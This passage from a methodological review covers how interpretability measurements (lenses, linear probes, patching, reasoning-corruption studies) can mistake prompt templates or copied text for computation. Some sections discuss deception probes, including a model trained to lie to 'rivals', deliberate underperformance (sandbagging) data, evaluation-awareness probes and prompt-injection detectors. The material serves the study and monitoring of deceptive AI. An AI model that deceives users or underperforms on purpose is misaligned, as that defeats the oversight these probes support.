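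The experiments on option positions and letters later found a similar separation in multiple choice. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the label words can change which parts of the model contribute. It compares prompts that are identical except for their two labels, which are either arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar", or natural, such as "animal" and "food". With natural labels, the model's margin in favour of the right label tripled, and many more attention heads contributed to it. In the Qwen model, 37 of these heads were in layers 28 to 35, where the experimenters had found no contribution with arbitrary labels. In the Llama model, the additional heads were in layers 11 to 16.

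This is evidence that the computation changes as well as the wording of the answer. But the number of additional heads may be inflated, because the screen counted every head whose effect passed a fixed cutoff. When the margin triples, heads that were already contributing a little can pass it.

### When yes or no hides the answer

A model's answer can also depend on whether the question asks for a yes/no answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models on 80 questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by showing that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe at the final position recovered the answer supported by the evidence with at least 97% accuracy in every model, while the models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The logit lens on intermediate layers did little better than chance,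 at 50% to 58%. An experimenter looking for the layer where "yes" or "no" is read out would therefore have found no reliable one, although the probe already did well at layer 8.

To see whether the words "yes" and "no" were responsible, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same questions in other forms:

| Form of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes or No | About 18% |
| True or False | About 33% |
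| Yes or no in Chinese | About 29% |
| A or B, where A means yes and B means no | About 38% |
| A or B, where each letter stands for a causal direction | Nearly 100% |

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters helped only a little, but letting the model choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model encodes the right direction but fails to express it as a yes or no.

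However, the last two rows differ in more than form. To choose a direction, the model only has to pick which of two things affects the other, and in the smoking example common sense gives the right direction. The right option also appears to have always been A, so a preference for the first option would have helped. Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because the model usually chose B in the fourth row, where A was also right.

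The probe's success is harder to interpret. The matched prompts ask about opposite causal directions, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question. On stricter items designed to rule out such shortcuts, Qwen2.5-14B's yes/no answers were also right, so there was no gap to explain. Ding and Zhang also corrected 57% of one model's wrong answers by copying in the final-position state from a question it had answered correctly. But they copied it into the last layer, which replaces the model's output with its output for the other question. The experiments are good evidence that the form of a question can change the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had the right answer all along.

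### Leading spaces, capital letters and answers of several tokens

Even when the answer is always "B", an experimenter can track the wrong token. Many tokenizers treat "B" and " B", with a leading space, as different tokens, and the output layer scores them separately. After a prompt ending in "Answer:", the continuation is usually " B". If the experimenter tracks "B" instead, the lens may show the answer only in later layers or not at all.

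*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to handle the space before the answer letter. Some put it at the end of the prompt, so that the answer matches the letters in the list of options. Others keep it with the letter, as the tokenizer does by default. Lighteval, a widely used evaluation tool, handles the space differently in different datasets. The choice also changes where the measurement is taken, because a separate space replaces the colon as the final position. Wong and colleagues' opening bracket is a simple way to avoid the problem, because the letter normally follows it without a space.

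Capitalization causes similar errors, as the lower-case options in Llama3-8B show. Summing over spellings, as with "Dog" and "dog", works here too, provided the lower-case letter isn't also likely to start another reply. Summing would not have removed "neutral" from the sentiment task, because "neutral" is a different answer.

Multi-token answers can shift the readout layer much further. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to factual prompts, such as asking where the Statue of Liberty is. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers first reached the top rank at about layer 15 on average, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25. Within three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model has already written the earlier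 ones. After "New York", for example, "City" is a fairly obvious continuation.

The paper suggests that the first token of a long answer appears at a later layer because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But the short and long answers belong to different facts, and the facts with long answers may be less familiar. When the model recalled a wrong fact, long answers didn't need more layers than short ones on average, so length alone doesn't explain the delay.

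Whatever the cause, the ten-layer difference is larger than the seven-layer gap between the France and Colosseum questions. Comparisons of easy and hard questions should therefore use answers that have the same number of tokens and, where possible, are similarly familiar. In patching experiments scored only on the first token, the two answers must also start with different tokens. "New York" and "New Delhi" both start with "New", so the logit difference is zero in both runs and the recovery score is undefined.

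## Has a probe found the answer or the prompt template?

A probe can use anything in a model's states that correlates with the label. If all the training prompts with one label also share a phrase or layout, the probe may learn to recognise that phrase or layout instead of the answer. It can then score perfectly at a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer, which makes the readout layer seem earlier than it is.

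### When the label and the template coincide

Suppose someone trains a probe to detect whether a statement is true, using these four prompts:

| Prompt | Label | Opening word |
|---|---|---|
| "Fact: Paris is in France." | True | Fact |
| "Fact: Rome is in Italy." | True | Fact |
| "Claim: Paris is in Italy." | False | Claim |
| "Claim: Rome is in France." | False | Claim |

Truth and the opening word are aliased, meaning they agree on every training example, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns.

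Suppose the model's state consists of two numbers. The first is $a$ for a true statement and $-a$ for a false one. The second is $b$ after "Fact" and $-b$ after "Claim". A linear probe multiplies the two numbers by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results and answers "true" if the sum is positive. Any weights with $w_1 a + w_2 b > 0$ classify all four examples correctly, including weights with $w_1 = 0$, which ignore whether the statement is true.

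Probe training usually penalises large weights, which in this example makes each weight proportional to the size of its feature. For the new prompt "Claim: Paris is in France.", the state is $(a, -b)$, so the score is proportional to

$$a \cdot a + b \cdot (-b) = a^2 - b^2.$$

The probe gets this prompt right if truth is the stronger feature and wrong if the opening word is. In the second case, it also gets every other prompt with swapped openings wrong, and its AUC falls from 1 to 0 because it ranks every false statement above every true one. The state can therefore still contain information about truth when the AUC is far below 0.5, because the probe may be following a feature whose relation to truth has reversed.

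Testing on more prompts with the same two openings wouldn't reveal the problem. A control task wouldn't either, because the state contains the opening word, so the probe doesn't need to memorise it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give a real example of complete aliasing. They took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three datasets, one for each type. A probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy. When they removed everything in the states that a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

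They conclude that the probe detected only the format. But in this design the source dataset and the type of reasoning always vary together, so removing the effect of one would also remove any real difference in the other. No later correction can separate them, so the experimenter needs prompts that vary them independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) took a similar approach with a probe for whether a model is being tested, and misled it with ordinary requests in a benchmark's layout.

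### A lens study that corrected itself

The lenses don't learn from the experimenter's labels, but a comparison of lens readings can confuse content with template in the same way. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, discovered this in their own results. They applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-4B at the second-to-last token of each prompt and added up the probabilities of three groups of words: supporting words such as "true", refuting words such as "false", and hedging words such as "depends". They wrote twenty prompts of each of these kinds:

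| Kind of prompt | Content | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | An authoritative source states a true fact and a weaker source denies it | "Therefore, the claim that … is" |
| False belief | The user believes a common myth | "the answer to whether … is" |
| Factual control | A fact to complete | For example, "the country shaped like a boot is" |

In the first results, conflicting evidence made refuting words about 200 to 50,000 times as likely as in the factual control, depending on the layer. In all twenty false-belief prompts, hedging words were more likely than refuting words. In the conflict prompts, refuting words also became much less likely towards the last layer. This looked as if the model had formed a verdict and then suppressed it.

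But the endings differ too. "The claim that … is" invites a word like "true" or "false", "the answer to whether … is" invites "depends", and the factual control calls for the name of a currency. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues therefore ran three controls:

1. **Agreeing evidence.** They kept the conflict template but had the weaker source confirm the claim. Refuting words were still about 250 to 3,000 times as likely as in the factual control. The conflict itself added only a factor of about ten, with marginal statistical significance.
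2. **True beliefs.** They put true beliefs into the false-belief template. Hedging words were about as likely as before, with no significant difference at any layer.
3. **Generation test.** They let the model continue each conflict prompt for twelve tokens. It stated an explicit verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it wasn't suppressing one.

The third control also suggests why the verdict seemed to fade. The word after the second-to-last token is the prompt's "is", so the last layers should favour "is" over the verdict, which comes one token later.

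All three findings, as first stated, were therefore largely effects of the template. What survived was a comparison between the two kinds of verdict. With $F$ for the total probability of the refuting words and $T$ for that of the supporting words, the balance is

$$B = \log_{10} F - \log_{10} T.$$

If a template makes both kinds of word a thousand times as likely, $B$ stays the same. A template could still favour one kind over the other, but that cancels when both conditions use the same template. The average balance differed clearly between conflicting and agreeing evidence:

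| Layer | $B$, conflicting evidence | $B$, agreeing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | +1.57 | −0.84 |
| 25 | +1.72 | −1.58 |
| 28 | +0.93 | −1.42 |
| 30 | +0.70 | −0.94 |

The sign of $B$ correctly identified 18 of the 20 conflict prompts and 17 of the 20 agreement prompts. The difference between the two groups was largest at layer 25, where the ratio of refuting to supporting words was about 2,000 times as high for conflict prompts as for agreement prompts.

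This is a much better controlled result, but it doesn't show that the model weighs the evidence. The claims in the conflict prompts were true and the more authoritative source supported them, yet the balance favoured "false". The model may follow whichever source comes last, and Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues note that it often called true claims false after a denial. Putting the denial first would help test this. A smaller difference also remained between false and true beliefs, where no source denies anything, and the ratio was about 4 to 10 times as high for false beliefs. All these results come from one model and one token position.

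### Does asking about truth change the truth direction?

A truth direction is the set of weights that a linear probe uses to separate true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained such probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

One of their results closely resembles the toy example. They trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but their AUC on negated statements was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. In the training data, a statement is true exactly when the city belongs to the country, and "not" reverses that relationship. A threshold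 applied only to affirmative statements would therefore place the readout of truth at about layer 4, several layers too early.

Poulis and colleagues then asked whether an instruction changes the truth direction. They compared the bare statement with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular. The instruction also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the instruction, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it.

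The added text changes the final token, makes the prompt longer and gives the model something to do, so any of these could be responsible. The experimenters tested four further templates, including a meaningless sentence and a neutral instruction that kept the prompt at the same number of tokens:

| Before the statement | After it | Similarity to the bare statement's direction | Transfer between tasks |
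|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low | Better from arithmetic to facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Low | – |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High | – |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Fairly low | Like the bare statement |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Fairly low | Like the bare statement |

The last two rows are good evidence that the better transfer comes from asking about correctness, not from the extra tokens. But they also show that the direction can change even when the prompt doesn't ask about truth. The third row suggests that the suffix is a major cause of this change, because without "Answer:" the direction stays close to that of the bare statement. In that case, the probe reads the statement's own full stop instead of a later position.

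A changed truth direction is therefore weak evidence that a model processes truth differently, while a change in how well the probe works on other tasks is stronger evidence. Transfer may improve only when the prompt has both the question and the "Answer:" suffix, but the comparison without the suffix covered only the probes' directions, not their transfer. The improvement also varied between models, and in two Gemma models it appeared mainly when probes trained on counting tasks were applied to simpler facts.

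### A truth probe that ranks the truth backwards

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, deliberately built aliasing into an experiment. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn either. With rivals, they always differ, so a probe with an AUC of $A$ for the true bit has an AUC of exactly $1 - A$ for the required answer.

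Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in the rival prompts. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same states, so the low AUC doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The first probe's results also varied with depth. In one training run, it ranked the true bit correctly in earlier layers, but its AUC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. This fits the tendency of late layers to represent the next token, which for a rival is the false answer. The reversal did not appear in two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In those models, the probe trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

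The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so its better score may not come only from separating the two labels. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe could have been reading a copy of it. Both problems limit what we can conclude from the experiment about truth in general, but it still shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing.

### Holding out one wording at a time

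A probe trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones might just learn to recognise particular words. To test for this, Jayabahu wrote five pairs of instructions, trained a probe on four pairs and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each pair held out in turn. The test prompts also came from new rounds of the game. The table gives the AUC for detecting the deceptive instruction at the last token of the prompt in Gemma-2-9B:

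| Wording held out | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Third | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fourth | 1.000 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| Fifth | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the first layer in the table to pass is layer 8 for four of the wordings and layer 24 for the fifth, so changing only the test wording moves the measured readout layer by up to sixteen layers.

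Jayabahu attributes the difference to vocabulary. Four of the pairs contrast words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "correct" and "wrong", while one avoids such words and only states which value to report. In terms of the toy example, shallow layers contain a strong signal from the words and little or none from the meaning of the whole instruction, so a probe that relies on the words fails when they are missing. Deeper layers represent the instruction in a form that the wordings share, so the probe can transfer between them.

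Jayabahu tested this explanation by training on one wording and testing on another. At layer 8, transfer among the four pairs with telltale words gave an average AUC of 0.948, but transfer from them to the remaining pair averaged 0.497. Training on the pair without those words gave AUCs from 0.053 to 0.721 on the others. An AUC of 0.053 is an almost complete reversal, so that probe had probably learned an incidental feature that pointed the other way in the new wording. By layer 20, every combination scored above 0.96.

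In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, transfer was also worst, on average, to the pair without telltale words, but neither model showed Gemma's consistent reversals. Five wordings are a small sample, and a different set might have failed for another reason.

A second experiment helps explain why a probe's predictions can reverse. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding more than Q". When every training prompt uses "more than", the bit always matches whether the first queue is longer. A probe trained this way on Gemma-2-9B scored 1.000 at layer 8 on prompts with the same rule. When Jayabahu changed the rule to "fewer than", the probe's AUC was 0 at layers 16 and 20 but 0.939 at layer 28. At the shallower layers, the probe was reading the comparison between the queues, while layer 28 seems to combine that comparison with the rule.

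Training on both rules removed the shortcut, and the probe then stayed near chance through layer 16. When Jayabahu trained the probe on two templates and tested it on two others, its AUC at layer 20 was 0.29 lower on the new templates than on the ones it was trained on, but at layer 28 it was only 0.02 lower.

### Which tokens go into the average

When a probe reads a whole response, the experimenter has to combine the states at many tokens into one. This is called pooling, and it is usually done by averaging. In a response of 200 tokens, the last four make up only 2% of the full average, so averaging all the tokens can give the probe very different information from averaging only the last four.

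An experiment posted on an online forum shows how much this can matter. The experimenter trained deception probes on role-playing dialogue and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses from a dataset about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The experimenter then replaced each response with "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the option it had chosen. The AUC in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct changed in opposite directions:

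| States averaged | Original response | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The template raised the score by 0.21 with one type of pooling and lowered it by 0.19 with the other. These changes differ by about 0.40 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.45), so chance variation among the responses is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the interval doesn't include variation from retraining the probes.

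The reason is less clear. The experimenter trained a separate probe for each type of pooling, so the probes changed along with the tokens. The template also removed the written reasoning, which was the basis for labelling a response as deceptive, and always put the answer near the end, so it is unclear what a good score on the templated responses would mean. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that gives a behaviour away lowers a probe's AUC by 8 to 38 points, so losing the reasoning could easily matter. The test data also had an aliasing problem, since knowing only a question's source dataset was enough for an AUC of 0.946.

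The states came from a little over a quarter of the way up the stack, where Jayabahu's results suggest wording effects may be especially strong. A comparison of readout layers should therefore pool the same tokens in both conditions, and ideally repeat the analysis with another pooling method.

### What a held-out template can establish

A probe that works on a template absent from its training data can't be relying only on features specific to the training templates. It also helps to train a simple classifier on the text alone and see whether it transfers too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for published truth probes, using short sequences of letters and words from each statement. On two datasets of number comparisons, the text classifier reached 97 to 99% accuracy, so the probes' success there showed little. But when Garg trained the classifier on those datasets and tested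 it on statements about Spanish translations, it scored 49% while the probes scored 97%, so the wording of the comparisons can't explain the probes' transfer.

Testing a probe on a held-out template cannot reveal a shortcut that the template shares with the training templates. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. A classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths had an AUC of at least 0.91, even in applications it had not been trained on. To expose the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in the same conversation without the attack.

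Two meanings of the label can also stay confounded in every wording. Jayabahu's probes detected the deceptive instruction in new wordings, but this doesn't show that they detected lying, because the model usually obeyed. Only two wordings produced enough cases of both obedience and disobedience to distinguish the instruction from lying. At the last layer, the AUC for whether the model had obeyed the instruction and lied was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other.

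If a probe fails on a new template, either it learned the wrong feature or the model represents the answer differently there. Retraining the probe on the new template can help distinguish the two. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained truth probes on statements with typos, unusual word order or translations, and the probes still did worse as the text became less typical. Poor transfer can't explain that decline, so truth must have become harder for these probes to read from the model's internal states.

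But retraining can also create a difference. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and retrained a probe on the ally prompts for each version. The retrained probes' AUC for the true bit in the rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe, trained only on another version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On the version where the retrained probe scored 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally prompts. Experimenters should therefore report results from both a fixed probe and a retrained one.

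Probing studies should also report the result for each held-out wording separately. In Jayabahu's test of five wordings, the average AUC at layer 8 was 0.87, which looks fairly good, but the probe scored below chance on one wording.

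## When reasoning precedes the answer, does the measurement find computation or copying?

Suppose the Colosseum prompt includes reasoning: "The Colosseum is in Italy. The capital of Italy is Rome. Answer:". At the final colon, the model no longer has to work out the answer, because it can copy "Rome" from the prompt. "Rome" will appear in the logit lens at whatever layer the model copies earlier words, and patching the written "Rome" will change the answer. The France question with its own reasoning would probably give a similar layer, even though it needs one step fewer.

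The same problem affects corruption studies, a common way to find out which reasoning steps a model depends on. Experimenters introduce errors into one part of a written chain of reasoning, give the chain back to the model and measure how far accuracy falls. Even if errors in the last steps do the most damage, this doesn't show that the decisive computation happens there. The last step often includes a sentence like "The answer is 42", and changing it to 43 gives the model a wrong number to copy.

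### Removing the answer statement

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. The model then read the question with the corrupted solution and gave an answer. Garcia repeated the test after removing the final "The answer is …" sentence. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B:

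| Part corrupted | Original solutions | Answer statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the score by 76 points with the answer statement and by 4 points without it. Without the statement, the middle third mattered most, though only by 6 points. The model solved only 6% of the problems from the question alone, so it wasn't ignoring the solutions.

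Removing a statement can have side effects, however. For some tests, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", and Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. With a more neutral replacement, "The calculation above gives the result.", accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original solutions, and corrupting the last third raised it by 12 points. Garcia therefore focused on the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the statement and 11 without it. This ninefold difference may overstate the statement's effect, because the selection favours problems that the model can solve without it.

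Garcia also tested 60 synthetic problems whose solutions never state the answer. Corrupting the first third of the solution lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%. Garcia takes this reversal as further evidence that sensitivity follows the position of the answer text. But these solutions contain no answer text, and their first steps define the quantities that later steps use. The drop may therefore reflect a real dependence on those first steps.

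Adding an answer statement to these solutions is a better test. A correct statement raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, while an incorrect one lowered it to zero and made the model repeat the stated wrong answer 62% of the time.

### When the steps and the stated answer disagree

To compare the influence of the steps with that of the statement, Garcia combined right and wrong versions of both:

| Steps | Stated answer | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
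|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The stated answer matters more than the steps, but the steps also have an effect. Correcting them adds 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one when the stated answer is wrong, but at most 5 points when it is right. A study that always leaves the right answer at the end would miss most of the effect of the steps.

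The position of the stated answer matters too. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong stated answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% when it came in a header before the question. The effect also occurs when the model writes the solution itself. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong stated answer 69% of the time after its own reasoning and 63% after a prewritten solution.

Garcia gave several other models right steps with a wrong final statement:

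| Model | Followed the wrong statement | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

Garcia concludes that the effect weakens as models grow beyond 7 billion parameters. The table somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a more forceful wrong statement than the one used for the 32B model. The Qwen 2.5 models followed the ordinary wrong statement 59% of the time at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B, so the decline within that family is still large. But Qwen3-14B followed it far more often than Qwen 2.5-14B, so size isn't the only factor.

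A model can resist wrong statements and still give misleading results in a corruption study. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 17 points with the answer statement and by 2 points without it. In contrast, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on stayed at 100% whichever third of the original solutions Garcia corrupted, so there was no drop that removing the statement could reduce.

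### Copying the last number

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied the copying itself in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu gave each model a completed chain of reasoning followed by "####", the marker that comes before the final answer in GSM8K, and let it write the answer. Changing every number in the reasoning except the right answer left Qwen2.5-1.5B at 100% accuracy and Llama-3.2-1B at 99%. Changing the right answer as well reduced their accuracy to 8% and 12%.

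Liu then inserted a wrong number between the right answer and the marker. The two models copied it 87 to 95% of the time, but the rate depended on the words around it. They copied the number 89% and 88% of the time when it followed "the answer is", compared with 45% and 26% when it stood alone and 21% and 34% when it followed "Note:". They therefore copy the last number mainly when the text presents it as the answer.

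Copying can also hide what a model is able to compute. Liu compared these conditions in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Text before the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 11% |
| Right steps, then a wrong final number | 8% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 40% |

Deleting the wrong number raised accuracy by 32 points, so the model could use the steps when it had no stated answer to copy. About three quarters of the problems it recovered needed only one more operation. The other two models, Llama and Gemma-2-2B, gained 10 and 5 points.

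When the models wrote their own reasoning, their final answers matched the last number in it 96 to 97% of the time, and 91 to 96% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu counts this as evidence of copying. But a model that computed a wrong answer, wrote it down and then repeated it would produce the same match, whether or not it had used the earlier steps to compute it.

The copying can be mistaken for a solution mechanism inside the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, Liu disabled the five attention heads that looked most at the written answer. The heads most sensitive to this were in the later layers, from 10 to 15. Accuracy fell from 99% to 79%, while disabling five random heads had no effect. An experimenter who used the same prompts to find the layers that solve the problem could easily pick out these heads, although they seem mainly to retrieve a number from the text. (Setting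 the heads' outputs to their average instead of zero cost at most 6.5 points, so some of the larger drop may come from the disruption.)

Larger models copied the inserted number much less often, about 10% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 5 to 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to conflict with Garcia's finding that Qwen2.5-7B usually followed a wrong statement. The difference may be because Liu left the statement of the right answer in place before the wrong number, while Garcia replaced it. A 7B model may be able to choose the right answer when both are stated but still follow a wrong one when it stands alone.

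### Does this happen outside arithmetic?

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found a similar effect in newer models on questions that combine several facts, as the Colosseum question does. They had a model reason from an edited passage, such as one that gave Jimmy Fallon a false birthplace. They then swapped in the original passage and asked for the answer. When the model continued directly from its old reasoning, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 66 to 87% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

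In another setup, which put the old reasoning and the current passage in a new request, three models followed the current passage 30 to 61 percentage points more often. Yet the drop in accuracy from removing the reasoning differed by at most 4.7 points between the two setups. Removing the reasoning therefore measures how much it helps, but not whether the model will follow it over better evidence.

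Much of the difference between the setups comes from the order of the text. The new request ended with the passage, while the direct continuation ended with the reasoning. Moving the reasoning to the end of the new request closed 60 to 91% of the gap for two of the models, but less of it for the third, gpt-oss-20b.

Model size helped less than it did in Garcia's experiments. When continuing from their old reasoning on one dataset, Qwen3-4B followed the current passage in 9% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 21%. Here all the reasoning supported the outdated conclusion, whereas the correct steps in Garcia's experiments contradicted the wrong statement, which may have made that error easier to overcome.

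### When does the answer appear during the reasoning?

A model can compute an answer while it writes its reasoning and then copy it at the end. To see whether the answer was available earlier, Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for the answer immediately. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 24% after four, compared with 56% after the full chain. Qwen 2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. In both models, fewer than 5% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step.

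This makes it unlikely that the models usually settle on the answer before they start reasoning. It is less informative about the later steps. The full chain may state the answer, so some of the rise from 24% to 56% could come from copying. A model may also have worked out part of the answer without being able to give it when interrupted.

Probes can look for partial results that a model hasn't written yet. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out the solution in a fixed order: "B = 5", then "A = 1 + 5", then "A = 6". For every token position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the experimenters trained a separate linear probe to recover the value of each variable. They defined the time at which a variable $v$ becomes available as

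$$t^{*}(v) = \min\{t : \max_\ell \mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v) > 0.9\},$$

which is the first position where a probe at any layer is more than 90% accurate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was 18% accurate before the reasoning began and 97% accurate during it. For B, which needs only one addition, accuracy rose from 51% to 100%. The values typically became decodable a few tokens before the model wrote them. At that point the model had no written value to copy, so it must have done the addition itself. The pattern was similar in all nine models tested.

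A probe might do such simple arithmetic itself, but another result makes this less likely. Some problems included a third equation, such as "C = 4 + 5", that the model didn't need. The probes never exceeded 44% accuracy on C, even though they could have added its two numbers in the same way.

Kudo and colleagues also patched in states from a different problem while keeping the text of the reasoning fixed. Patching the most recent relevant equations often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the original problem had little effect. They conclude that the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. The test stops at "A =", before the 6 appears, so the model can't copy the 6, but it can copy the 5 from "A = 1 + 5" and add 1. In these problems, the model seems to combine copying with a small computation at each step. The original problem may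 have little effect simply because the reasoning has already restated everything the model needs.

### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether a single hidden state from a chain of thought contains enough information to solve the problem. In the donor run, the model reasoned step by step through a GSM8K problem. In the recipient run, it was given the same problem and told to give only the final number. They replaced the recipient's state at the final position with the state of one token from the donor's reasoning, then let the model continue.

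Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 9% of the problems correctly when told not to show steps. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the original reasoning had failed. The number of patches tried makes that figure less impressive. Patching a chain of 125 tokens at 16 layers gives 2,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.25% per attempt would produce at least one success on 99% of the problems.

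The actual success rate per patch was much higher, at roughly 20 to 35% depending on the layer. But success depended heavily on what the model wrote after the patch:

| Output after the patch | Share with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short reasoning step | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right about as often as without a patch. Most of the successes therefore came from the patch making the model reason in writing, despite an instruction not to in the recipient's prompt. This would also explain why states from the first quarter of the chain worked best, although they come before most of the calculations. It could also explain the recoveries from failed reasoning, since a second attempt may succeed.

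To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length. About 21% of these replacements still led to the right answer. The content of the state clearly matters, but the state could carry an instruction to reason rather than a solution. Patching in a state from reasoning on a different problem would help separate these explanations. If that worked equally well, the patch would not need to carry anything about the answer.

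Some late states may still contain the answer. When the experimenters limited the output to fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter of the chain recovered the most problems. But they had to search at least 50 combinations of position and layer, and the last quarter is where the donor is most likely to have already written the answer.

### Answer or place in the template?

As a model works through a fixed template, its states change both because it gets closer to an answer and because it reaches a new part of the template. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, call the second cause the cursor. A probe that seems to detect the model settling on an answer might only detect that the model has reached a particular line of the template, such as the fourth.

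They studied Qwen3-4B on questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model filled in two partial sums, the total, its parity and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token, they calculated how strongly the model favoured each verdict,

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

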